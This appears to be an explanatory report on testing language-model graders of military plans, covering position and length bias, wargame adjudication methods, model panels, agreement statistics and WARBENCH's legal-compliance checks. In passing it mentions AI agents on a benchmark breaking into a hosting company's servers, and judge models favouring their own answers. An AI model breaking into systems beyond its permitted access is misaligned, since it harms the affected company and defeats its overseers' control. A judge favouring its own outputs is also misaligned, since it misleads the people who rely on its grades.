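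The rule for combining the items matters as well. If a plan must pass all ten items, and each item wrongly fails 5% of sound plans independently of the others, the share of sound plans that pass is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The list would reject two in five sound plans, even though no single item would look faulty. When Asgari and colleagues allowed one failed item on a similar model-written list, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. A staff could allow one failure among the minor items but none among the critical ones.

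Giving the model no list is worse in another way. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 only for a verdict, it passed every report that had missed a real security problem, because they hadn't asked it to check for completeness.

### The order in which the model reads the plans

When a model compares two texts, its choice may depend on which one comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles and showed them each pair in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the choice on 24% of pairs for the most consistent model and 53% for the least consistent.

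Models usually favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. If the same holds for plans, a prompt that gives the higher headquarters' order and then the courses of action may favour the first course of action.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found smaller effects in most of the 21 models they tested on general questions. They measured how far one position's share of wins was from the 50% expected of a neutral judge. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Larger and newer models mostly did better, though GPT-5.4 had a gap of 8.3 points.

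The two studies probably differ in large part because of their material. The summaries were so alike that a model had little basis for preferring one, and Zarei and colleagues suggest that models then fall back on position. A staff drops infeasible options before comparing the rest, so the remaining plans may also be close in quality.

Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. When Norman and colleagues reran Qwen 3 8B, its verdicts were almost perfectly consistent because it kept favouring the same position. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders, count a win only if the same plan wins both times, and otherwise record a tie.

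Zarei and colleagues also let the models answer "equal". With the ordinary prompt, this increased disagreement between the two presentation orders in six of eight settings, often because a model called a pair equal in one order and named a winner in the other. The option worked better when the models assessed each criterion separately and analyzed the summaries in writing before choosing. Compared with judging by criterion alone, adding the written analysis and the "equal" option cut disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%. But the models then called more than half of the comparisons equal in both orders, and named the same winner both times in only 9% to 29%. No people judged the summaries, so nobody knows how many of those ties were right. A staff that adopts this method should expect to make most of the close decisions itself.

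The order in which a rubric lists the possible scores can also affect the score a model gives a single plan. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests a remedy that rotates the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

### The length of the plans

In the same newspaper test, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. When the researchers kept every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one still won 57%, though it was usually longer by only about one word. Norman and colleagues, however, found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011) in any of their 21 models. They used one prompt and one measure, and they warn against assuming that length bias has gone away.

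Preferring longer texts is not always a bias, because a longer summary can contain more of what the reader needs. In *MA-Bench*, which gives no points for style, the rank correlation between a brief's length and its score was 0.70 without a length limit and 0.26 with a cap of 3,000 words. Removing the cap raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.078, presumably because the extra pages covered more items. A cap is useful because a commander has limited time, and a grader without one rewards a staff for sending everything.

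Asking a model for a specific length does not reliably produce it. In the newspaper test, the best model's first drafts came within 10% of the target length 60% of the time, and the worst model's did so 7% of the time. The researchers used a program that counted the words and returned each summary to the model that drafted it until the length fitted the target. Repeated cutting can remove content, so for a military plan it is safer to apply the limit to a summary made for the grader than to the plan itself, and to have an officer confirm that no task is missing from the summary.

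### Rigid, semi-rigid and free adjudication

Even when the form of the grade is fixed, the model may have to decide how much a weakness matters. Wargamers have argued for two centuries about how much freedom to give an umpire. The Prussian wargames of the 1820s used tables and dice to settle moves, but by the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) applies wargamers' names for these methods to grading by AI. Most of the names come from the US Naval War College's handbook. The right-hand column below adds an invented example.

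| Method | How the umpire decides | The same method in grading a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Fixed rules and data set the result | A unit without a resupply route costs 10 points |
| Semi-rigid | Rules set the result, but the umpire may change it | The model may change the 10 points to anything from 5 to 15, with a written reason |
| Free | The umpire relies on professional judgement | The model decides what the missing route should cost |
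| Panel | Several people judge separately and the median counts | Several models each set a cost and the staff uses the median |

The usual arrangement is to put a rubric in the prompt and let the model choose a score. Epstein considers this closest to free adjudication, so many builders may have given their grader more discretion than they intended.

### Epstein's experiment with fixed dice

To see the effect of discretion, Epstein replayed 378 player actions from nine games of a computer-run exercise. The exercise was about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including investigators and a regulator, followed fixed scripts. For each action, the player stated the odds of success and gave arguments for and against. The adjudicator set a difficulty and a modifier, and the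 action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reached the difficulty.

Under the rigid method, the stated odds determine the difficulty:

difficulty = (100 − stated odds in per cent) ÷ 5, rounded, + 1

The modifier is the number of arguments for the action minus the number against, up to 3 either way, plus any adjustment for resources.

For stated odds of 60%, the difficulty is 40 ÷ 5 + 1 = 9, because 12 of the die's 20 faces, or 60%, show 9 or more. In the paper's example, the rules add a modifier of 2, so a roll of 10 becomes 12 and the action succeeds. When Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled freely on the same action and roll, it set the difficulty at 12 and added no modifier, so the action failed.

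Because the rolls stayed the same, any change in outcome came from the adjudicator. Epstein used two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, and gave them the same information under both methods. In semi-rigid adjudication, they started from the rulebook's numbers and could adjust them. In free adjudication, they set the difficulty themselves and treated the player's odds as one claim among others.

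Epstein then had each judge rule on the same actions a second time to measure its noise floor, the share of outcomes that changed.

| Outcomes changed | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, run again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, run again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 replaced by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

The last row overstates the difference between the models, because some outcomes would have changed even without a replacement. Under free adjudication, the two noise floors averaged 14.7% on the actions compared, so replacing the model added only about 3 percentage points. It added about the same under semi-rigid adjudication. Nine games are too few to be sure of either increase. The effect of discretion is much clearer, since neither judge was steadier under free adjudication in any of the nine games.

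A judge would be expected to vary less when it starts from a fixed number, and the experiment measures how much less. The starting number could still be a bad one. Here it came from the player's own claim, so an overconfident player would get an easy target. A plan grader should take its starting number from something the drafter does not control, such as movement tables or consumption rates.

A model's permission to adjust the rulebook's difficulty also needs numerical limits. Under the same semi-rigid instructions, Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty for 93% of actions, while Opus kept it for only 16%.

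Many of the changes canceled out in each adjudicator's total number of successes. A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the total rose only from 271 to 279. A staff that compared only two graders' pass rates could conclude that the graders agreed when they were passing different plans.

Some of the exercise's conclusions depended on very few rulings. The conclusion that the next generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work rested on 15 rulings across the nine games, and the number of games in which this happened changed every time Epstein reran a judge. By contrast, the conclusion that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every judge's first run, and in eight on one repeat. A staff might similarly find that its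 preferred course of action wins only because of one ruling about a river crossing.

These results do not show which rulings were right, because the exercise had no correct answers and no human umpires ruled on the same actions. The exercise also did not involve a military plan, and its scripted players could not react to rulings. The second runs came six weeks after the first, so model updates may have caused some of the changes. Epstein runs a wargaming consultancy and could profit from wider use of these methods. The percentages should not be applied to a plan grader, but they are a strong reason to measure how much that grader's scores vary when it is rerun on the same plan.

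### What a panel of models adds

Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6 made up the panel, and each ruled separately using the free adjudication prompt. Removing any one model and retaking the median changed 3.8% of outcomes on average, so no single model dominated. But Epstein ran the panel only once, so how much its outcomes vary between identical runs is unknown. Models can also agree because they make the same errors.

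The members could be "not sure", which some wargame designers treat as useful information about a ruling. A ruling counted as unsure if the model put its confidence below 0.4. The lowest confidence in 1,511 rulings was 0.56, so none counted as unsure. A builder who wants the grader to pass hard cases to an officer cannot count on the model to flag them.

Disagreement within the panel was no better as a warning. Epstein expected the panel to depart from the rulebook more often when its members were far apart. The panel changed 9.1% of outcomes when they were close together and 10.5% when they were far apart, and the correlation was only 0.02. The test was limited because a panel can depart from the rulebook without being wrong or unstable. Until someone tests this on plans, a staff should not assume that a unanimous panel needs less checking.

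A panel should also combine its members' final results, rather than the numbers used to calculate them. Four members of one panel once returned difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12, with modifiers of 3, 3, 9 and 6. The resulting chances of success were 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%, which are fairly close even though the difficulties varied widely. The first version of the panel took the median difficulty and the median modifier separately, which produced combinations that no member had chosen. The corrected version calculates each member's chance of success and takes the median of those. Likewise, a panel that grades plans on several criteria should calculate each model's total score before combining the totals.

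### Trials at NATO and the US Army War College

Military wargamers have begun to use language models as adjudicators, though without measurements like these. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes an experiment in Stavanger, Norway, on 28 November 2025. When AI played the whole game without people, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When it worked with people, it taught the rules well but was weaker at carrying them out. After putting the rules into a structured format, the team found that the AI followed them significantly better and adjudicated more clearly.

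This result is consistent with the argument for giving a model firm rules. However, the centre published no error counts, and the people may have improved with practice between the two runs. The result also concerns whether the AI followed the game's rules, which is easier to check than whether its rulings were realistic.

The US Army War College gave its models much more freedom in Pacific Strategy, a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Three of its staff, Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, describe the game in *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (2025). The instructors gave a model both teams' written moves, along with the course and scenario material, and asked it to recommend an outcome. They supplied no criteria, so the model chose its own. It weighed risk against decisiveness and considered how well each team combined different kinds of forces and worked with allies.

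The criteria happened to resemble the curriculum, but the model could have used different ones on the next turn. The article suggests that future instructors could upload a list of what the model should look for, which would move the game towards semi-rigid adjudication.

The instructors made the most important decisions. When the moves led to large-scale combat, they decided who won and the model worked out the losses, which in one turn were about 70% of two Chinese amphibious brigades in a failed landing. The instructors also corrected invented details and reviewed every report before the students received it. The article calls the results universally positive, but that judgement comes from people who ran or supported the game and is more about teaching than accuracy.

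### What a report of machine grading should state

A commander who receives a machine's grade needs to know how much of it depends on the grader. Epstein proposes that anyone who publishes such grades add an eight-item adjudication statement. The table adapts the items to a plan grader.

| Item | What the staff should state |
|---|---|
| Method | How far the model may depart from the rules, and whether it may answer "not sure" |
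| Model and settings | The exact version, its provider and settings, the software that runs it, and what happens when it refuses or returns an unreadable answer |
| Rubric | The full text, in the order in which the model reads it |
| Agreement between models | How many rulings change when another developer's model grades the same plans |
| The model's share | How much of the score comes from its judgement and how much from fixed calculations |
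| Human audit | How many rulings people checked, who they were and how often they disagreed |
| Basis of each conclusion | How many rulings it rests on |
| Noise floor | How many rulings change when the same model grades the same plans again |

The model's share of the score limits how much a poor grader can distort it. If calculations such as march times and fuel supply account for 85% of the score, changing the model can move the total by at most 15 points out of 100. That can still reverse the order of two plans with close scores.

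When the model chooses between plans, the statement should also include the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the plans, and any limit on length. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs with the model's randomness set to zero. A staff that uses other settings in practice should measure the noise floor with those settings, since they produce the grades the commander sees.

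Epstein expects that graders can fill in everything except the noise floor from records they already keep. This expectation is optimistic for the human audit, which Epstein's own statement lists as planned but not done. Unlike a second run, which needs only computing time, an audit takes experienced officers away from planning.

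## Testing the grader against human experts

A grader can return the same verdict on every run and still be wrong. To find out how often it is right, a staff has to compare its verdicts with those of officers who graded the same plans. The result depends on how the staff measures agreement and how well the officers agree with one another.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of plans on which the grader and the officer reach the same verdict. It is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,351 Chinese court cases with both the trial and the appeal judgment, and the appeal court upheld the trial court in 89.3% of them. A program that always answered "upheld" would therefore agree with the appeal court 89.3% of the time. Likewise, if officers pass nine plans in ten, a grader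 that passes every plan will agree with them 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two graders would reach if each assigned verdicts at random but kept its own proportions of them. The program that always prints "upheld" has an observed agreement of 0.893. Its chance agreement is also 0.893 (0.893 × 1 + 0.107 × 0), so its kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance.

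On a widely used scale, which Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) adopt in *Judge's Verdict*, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. These labels are only conventions. A commander may find "substantial" agreement far too low for checking fire support but more than enough for sorting drafts.

When graders give marks on a scale, a weighted kappa is more suitable because it counts close marks as partial agreement. Percentages can make agreement on such marks look much better than it is. In the medical study *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American doctors compared pairs of AI-written answers on a five-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Two doctors who rated the same pair came within one point of each other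 74% to 77% of the time, but two people picking at random among the three middle points would do so 78% of the time. The doctors' weighted kappa was 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify, and between 0.23 and 0.38 for accuracy and the other three qualities.

### Rank correlation

If the grader puts plans in order, the staff can measure how closely its order matches an officer's. Kendall's tau does this by counting pairs of plans:

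tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose an officer ranks three courses of action A, B, C and the model ranks them A, C, B. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. Spearman's correlation, another common measure, compares the rank numbers and also runs from −1 to 1.

Correlation doesn't measure how severe a grader is. A grader that gives every plan two marks more than the officers do correlates perfectly with them, even if it passes plans that they would reject. Han and colleagues found that this matters in practice when they compared 54 models with people who had marked 1,994 answers to factual questions. The marks of 36 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human mark, but only 27 of those models also agreed with individual people about as well as the people agreed with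 one another, or better.

### The human ceiling

Agreement between experts is often called the human ceiling, because a grader cannot be expected to match officers who disagree with each other. It varies widely with the task. Han and colleagues' human markers had an average kappa of 0.801, but they compared each answer with a reference answer and had first passed a 350-item trial. The doctors in Feng and colleagues' study had no reference answer and agreed much less. A plan has no reference answer either, so the level of agreement between officers may well be closer to that of the doctors.

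A grader's kappa with experts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agree with each other. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to grade appeal judgments written by other models, and checked it against four legal experts on 50 cases. The kappa was 0.452 on whether the appeal should succeed. They call this substantial agreement, but it is moderate on the usual scale. The result would be poor if the experts nearly always agreed with each other and excellent if they agreed as little as the doctors did, but the paper does not report their agreement on those cases.

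A grader can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. This happened in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), in which Artiles, Weiss and colleagues had 50 people compare AI-written research reports. The participants were recruited online and had graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI. Each person judged one of ten pairs of reports, with five people per pair. GPT-5.5 judged the same pairs and matched 68% of the individual human choices, while two people judging the same pair agreed only 58% of the time. It also agreed with the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

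This does not make GPT-5.5 a better judge than the experts. Suppose that one report in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it 70% of the time. Two experts will then agree in

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of cases, exactly as observed. A judge that was always right would match an individual expert 70% of the time, because only the expert would be making errors. GPT-5.5's 68% is close to that, but ten pairs of reports are very few, and the 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%. The figures would also fit a model that shares the experts' tastes, including any mistaken ones.

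A vendor can make the claim that its grader "matches experts better than they match each other" true by recruiting careless or poorly qualified experts. Before giving the claim any weight, a buyer should ask who the experts were and how often they agreed.

### The validation of *WARBENCH*

*WARBENCH* checks model graders against human experts on judging compliance with the law of war. Its 136 scenarios come from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. For very large wars, the researchers used a single engagement, such as the 1945 Handan campaign in the Chinese Civil War. In each scenario a model acts as the commander and writes a course of action.

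Three experts in military law turned broad principles into checklists for grading these plans. For proportionality, for example, a judge model must compare the expected military advantage with the expected harm to civilians, following past cases. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 then apply the checklists. A majority vote decides each legal item, and the tactical score is the average of the three models' marks. All three were also among the nine models whose plans they graded, so they may have favored their own plans.

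To validate the method, the researchers compared five models' verdicts on 27 of the scenarios with those of human experts. Each model judged the same plans once with the checklist and once without it, using its own view of the law. With the checklist, the models were right 88.9% of the time on average and wrongly judged 6.2% of the lawful plans unlawful. Without it, accuracy fell to 71.1% and the false-alarm rate rose to 20.0%.

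The paper does not give the miss rate, the share of unlawful plans that a judge let through, but it can be worked out from the reported percentages. The individual false-alarm rates are 0%, 7.7%, 15.4% and 23.1%, which correspond to 0, 1, 2 and 3 out of 13. The only split of the 27 cases that fits all the results is 13 lawful plans and 14 unlawful ones. This split and the counts and kappas below are inferred from the percentages.

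| Judge | Missed with checklist (of 14) | Missed judging freely (of 14) | False alarms with checklist (of 13) | False alarms judging freely (of 13) | Kappa with checklist | Kappa judging freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
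| Qwen3.5-397B | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Claude Opus 4.6 with the checklist shows how the kappas come about. It agreed with the experts on 25 of 27 plans, or 0.926. The experts called 13 plans lawful and 14 unlawful, while Claude called 15 lawful and 12 unlawful. Chance agreement is therefore

(13 ÷ 27 × 15 ÷ 27) + (14 ÷ 27 × 12 ÷ 27) = 0.498

and kappa is (0.926 − 0.498) ÷ (1 − 0.498) = 0.85.

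Across the five models, the checklist cut the number of unlawful plans passed from 26 out of 70 to 11 out of 70. Models judging freely had therefore passed more than a third of the unlawful plans, which is not obvious from their accuracy of 71.1%. Accuracy also doesn't show how the two best judges differed. Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro were each right 25 times, but both of Claude's errors were unlawful plans that it passed, while GPT-5.4 Pro passed one unlawful plan and judged one lawful plan unlawful. A legal adviser would probably prefer GPT-5.4 Pro's errors, though a difference of one case is too small to choose a model on.

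### What 27 cases can establish

With only 27 cases, chance could have affected these results considerably. A judge that is right on 25 of them could plausibly have a long-run accuracy of about 77% to 98%. The miss rate is even less certain because it is based on only 14 cases. Claude missed 2 of those, which is consistent with a long-run miss rate of about 4% to 40%. Claude raised no false alarms on the lawful plans, but its long-run false-alarm rate could still be up to about 23%.

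The checklist's advantage is better supported than any single figure, because all five models made fewer errors of both kinds with it. But the five results are not independent, since every model judged the same 27 plans. If those plans happened to suit the checklist, all five models would have benefited.

*WARBENCH* also does not report how often the experts agreed with one another, so readers cannot compare that figure with how often the model judge agreed with the experts. It does not say whether the people who supplied the correct verdicts had also written the checklists. If they had, a judge applying the checklists would partly reproduce their reading of the law, and other lawyers might agree with the judge less.

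It also matters how hard the errors in the 14 unlawful plans were to spot. According to *WARBENCH*, small models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning their protected status, while the leading models mostly made subtle errors of proportionality. A judge should catch the hospital strikes much more easily, but a headquarters using a strong drafting model would mainly face the proportionality errors. The paper does not identify which models wrote the 27 plans.

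The validation also tested the judges one at a time, whereas the benchmark relies on a majority vote of three. The vote may well be more accurate than the individual judges, but nobody measured its accuracy. The paper cites 87% agreement between pairs of judges as support, but agreement doesn't measure accuracy.

About half the test plans were unlawful, probably a much higher share than among a real staff's plans. Suppose GPT-5.4 Pro kept the same error rates with the checklist (1 in 14 and 1 in 13) in a headquarters where only 8 plans in 100 were unlawful. It would still be right about 92% of the time, but kappa would fall from 0.85 to 0.62, and about half the plans it judged unlawful would be lawful. Miss and false-alarm rates carry over to a new setting better than accuracy or kappa does, provided the plans are about as hard to judge.

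### Legal compliance and whether a plan would work

The 27-case test covers only whether a plan obeys the law. *WARBENCH* also gives each plan a tactical score out of 10, with up to 3 points for choosing targets, 3 for allocating forces, 2 for timing and 2 for protecting friendly troops. Full marks for allocation require an "optimal" use of forces, which is a matter of military judgement. The researchers did not check these scores against officers' assessments.

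One of the paper's examples shows how far the two kinds of judgement can diverge. Government troops must reopen a road that rebels control from a six-storey building next to a crowded maternity hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2's plan discusses proportionality and forbids tanks to fire high explosive at the building. It calls for a false radio message about a helicopter attack to scare the rebels off the roof, but the researchers point out that the rebels would know helicopters could not attack in the dust storm. The plan also turns 250 ordinary infantrymen into 125 sniper teams and orders them to shoot at fuel cans on vehicles, which the researchers say are in the courtyard by the hospital. An explosion there could kill the people the plan promises to protect.

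A judge looking for the right legal considerations would find several in this plan. But it would need knowledge of weather, weapons and soldiers to recognise that the plan would fail and that one of its orders endangers the hospital. *WARBENCH*'s 88.9% is not evidence that a model can grade that kind of knowledge.

### When the grader agrees only about the best

The clinical study by Feng and colleagues tested whether models rank answers as experts do. The doctors had compared pairs of answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. The researchers then gave the same pairs to the three general-purpose models, without naming the systems or providing a detailed rubric. The models generally agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best, but they ranked the other systems differently.

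The average tau with the doctors was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. Combining the three models into a panel gave −0.067, worse than Gemini or Claude alone. There were six pairs of systems on each of five qualities, or 30 pairs in all. If there were no ties, Gemini put 22 of them in the doctors' order, Claude 19, the panel 14 and GPT-5.5 12. In that case, the panel did not rank OpenEvidence, the doctors' favourite, first on every quality, since doing so would have put at least 15 pairs in the doctors' order.

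These correlations probably make the models look worse than they are. The doctors judged Claude's and Gemini's answers almost equally accurate, yet a model that reversed those two lost as much as one that reversed a pair with a clear difference. The models were also allowed very little reasoning when they judged. With only four systems, one reversed pair on one quality changes the average tau by 0.067, which equals the distance between the panel's result and zero.

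The study still gives a staff comparing courses of action a reason to test more than the grader's first choice, because commanders often keep the second-best plan in reserve in case the first fails. Three courses of action give only three pairs, so one set of plans provides almost no evidence of how well the grader ranks them. The staff would have to compare the grader's rankings with the officers' over many sets.

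### Officers' grades and models' grades of staff work

A comparison of officers and models grading the same staff work would be much better evidence than studies of doctors or lawyers. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026), eight faculty examiners gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the college's oral examination in February and March 2026, and all four passed. Because the faculty graded the models, the study does not compare the two as graders.

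A model gave a grade in one instance, when the examiners asked Gemini to assess its own performance. It gave itself A, A and A− for the three parts of the rubric, while the faculty had given it B, B and B+. On the college's percentage scale, Gemini's marks average about 93 and the faculty's 85. A single case of self-grading is weak evidence of how Gemini would grade an officer's plan.

The study is more informative about the human examiners. Panels gave different grades, and Boyce and colleagues recommend calibrating the examiners. One examiner's grades for the models averaged in the A range, but in a survey afterwards the same person predicted below-average to failing grades. The examiners also knew that they were grading AI. Some of the variation must come from the models, since the panels held separate conversations and Gemini's voice broke up in longer sessions. Even so, human experts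 may agree fairly little when they grade this sort of work, which would limit how closely a model grader could match them.

Boyce and colleagues suggest that a model could score the examination transcripts alongside the faculty. This would provide the missing comparison between model and expert scores, at least for oral answers on strategy. Zhang and Li compared human and model marks for reports on simulated battles, which are closer to staff work, but they used only three human markers and did not cover plans. A staff that wants to know how well a grader matches its own officers will have to run the test itself.

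### Running a local validation

Checking the grader against other models can save officers' time, but it can't replace their judgment. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five models judged 400 answers from an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Simple checks found unusable scores, cut-off answers and a judge that gave almost everything the same mark. A staff should look for all of these problems before involving officers. But GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121 answers as containing invented facts, and none of the other judges supported 39 of those flags. Only experts could settle whether those 39 were errors the other judges had missed or false alarms. The researchers proposed an expert stage but have not carried it out.

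The test plans should be of the kind the grader will face, and the builder must not have used them to write the prompt or the rubric. A random sample may contain too few bad plans to measure the miss rate, so it is better to choose good and bad plans deliberately, as Yang and colleagues did when they tested models on 500 upheld and 500 reversed judgments. The table shows how the number of bad plans affects the result when the grader misses one in ten of them.

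| Bad plans in the sample | Missed by the grader | Plausible long-run miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3% to 30% |
| 50 | 5 | 4% to 21% |
| 100 | 10 | 6% to 17% |
| 200 | 20 | 7% to 15% |

Few staffs have 100 bad plans, so most may have to pool plans with other headquarters or insert faults into sound ones. Counting each checklist item as a separate case does not solve the problem, because items from the same plan are not independent tests. An officer or a model that misreads the plan may get several of them wrong.

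To measure the human ceiling, at least two officers must grade the same plans, and a third makes a majority possible. They should work in the specialty that the plans test, and record their grades before discussing them, because an agreed grade hides the disagreement that the staff needs to measure. If a plan takes 40 minutes to grade, three officers grading 60 plans each will spend a total of 120 hours. The total falls to 80 hours if all three grade 30 of the plans and one officer grades each of the other 30.

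The officers should not see the model's grades or know whether a person or a model wrote each plan. Feng and colleagues hid the systems' names, displayed all answers in the same format and randomised which answer appeared on the left. They also discarded ratings that took under ten seconds. A staff can easily copy all of these measures. The officers and the model should also get the same documents and rubric, or the test will partly measure who had better information.

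The staff should set the pass mark before it sees the results. DeShong and colleagues propose keeping a judge if its agreement with experts is not distinguishable from the experts' agreement with one another. The serious weakness of this rule is that almost every grader passes a very small test, which has too few plans to reveal a difference. A stricter rule is to set the highest miss rate the commander will accept and require the whole plausible range for the grader's true miss rate to fall below it. With a limit of 20%, a grader that missed 5 of 50 bad plans would fail and one that missed 10 of 100 would pass, because the larger test gives a narrower range.

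**The report.** Besides the noise floor and the other items in Epstein's adjudication statement, the results should include:

- how many plans the officers called good and bad, and how the staff chose them
- the number of misses and false alarms, with their plausible ranges, for each main type of fault
- the grader's average kappa with individual officers, next to the average kappa between officers
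- for rankings, how often the grader picked the officers' first choice, and tau over all the sets of plans.

After the count, another officer should read the plans on which the grader and the majority disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from the model. The majority will sometimes be wrong. This officer should also read a random selection of the plans on which everyone agreed. Re-examining only the disagreements can correct the officers' errors and so raise the grader's score, but it will never find the faults that the officers and the grader both missed.

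## Checking whether the grader is too lenient

Measures of agreement such as kappa count a score that is too high the same as one that is too low. For a staff, scoring a bad plan too high is usually the worse error, because that plan goes out to units, while a good plan scored too low only goes back to the planners. People call a grader lenient when it scores everything too high, leaves faults unreported, or overestimates how well friendly forces would do. A grader can have one of these weaknesses without the others, so each needs its own measure.

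| Weakness | Measure | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated scores | Average model score minus average expert score on the same plans | 7.1 − 5.8 = 1.3 points |
| Unreported faults | Miss rate on planted faults | 3 missed ÷ 10 planted = 30% |
| Optimism about friendly forces | Predicted losses ÷ losses from the staff's tables, for each side | Friendly 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6; enemy 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5 |

The loss ratio has to be calculated for each side. If the model in the example had predicted 18 enemy losses instead of 45, both ratios would be 0.6. It would then be underrating weapons in general, which is a different problem from favouring friendly forces.

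### Inflated scores and missed faults

Several comparisons with professionals have found that models mark too high, though by very different amounts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, had five models from 2025 grade written assessments of how risky different kinds of shop are for a payment company. The models' scores were on average 0.46 points out of 10 higher than those of 26 industry experts. Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, found a gap of 1.85 points out of 10 on patent drafts, but they had only one attorney for comparison.

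Models can also grade more harshly than people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research in which models gave essays lower scores than human markers did. A builder therefore has to measure how the model's scores differ from human scores on the kind of plans it will grade.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) is an early source on missed faults, in which models marked short answers to trivia questions. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were incomplete, such as a list of Tudor monarchs with some of their numbers missing. Current models are much stronger, but this weakness would still be serious in a plan grader. Omissions made up most of the failed items in *MA-Bench*, and models judging without a checklist in *WARBENCH* passed more than a third of the unlawful plans.

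Thakur and colleagues also estimated what a judge does when it is unsure. They assumed that it gives the right verdict with probability *p*, and otherwise answers "correct" with probability *q*. A *q* above 0.5 indicates leniency. For GPT-4 Turbo, *p* was 0.87 and *q* was 0.69, which gives:

- Chance of passing a wrong answer: 0.13 × 0.69 = 9%
- Chance of failing a right answer: 0.13 × 0.31 = 4%

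### The exercise of 12 November 2025

The Command and General Staff College exercise mentioned earlier is an example of optimism about friendly forces. According to *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, in Small Wars Journal, 32 officers in two staff groups played a joint campaign in the Indo-Pacific against an enemy trying to keep them out of the region. A language model on Vantage, an Army data platform, adjudicated each turn. It had the scenario, doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of missile effects. The officers entered friendly actions in a fixed-format spreadsheet and spent 60 to 90 seconds checking each ruling.

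The two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, plus a limited one on the contamination of a supply hub. Teams without AI completed one or two turns in that time. The article calls this a fivefold increase, but nine seems to be the total for both groups, which would mean each averaged four and a half.

In the sixth turn, the model found a fuel shortfall at a staging base that the officers planning supply had missed. It had been tracking consumption along contested sea routes, which is tedious for people to do under time pressure.

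The model was less reliable on combat. The officers used the missile tables to correct optimistic estimates of attrition, and made the enemy more lethal when the model underestimated the density of enemy missile salvoes. Earlier versions, which lacked the fixed format and other safeguards, had shown "unacceptable Blue bias", a bias towards friendly forces.

The salvo error shows why a staff must check the inputs to a loss estimate as well as the formula. The kill probabilities in the tables ran from 10% to 38%. Suppose 20 missiles arrive and each has a 25% chance of a kill:

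- Correct salvo: 20 × 0.25 = 5 expected kills
- Underrated salvo: 12 × 0.25 = 3 expected kills

The model would have used the right table and still predicted 40% too few losses.

The article does not say how often the officers made these corrections or how large they were. Its six authors are two instructors and four students who helped to build the system. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), an Army public affairs article, confirms this. They report that the groups with AI identified 40% more risks and branches than the others, but they do not explain how they calculated this figure. Groups that play more turns will probably list more risks anyway, and a model can list risks that do not exist.

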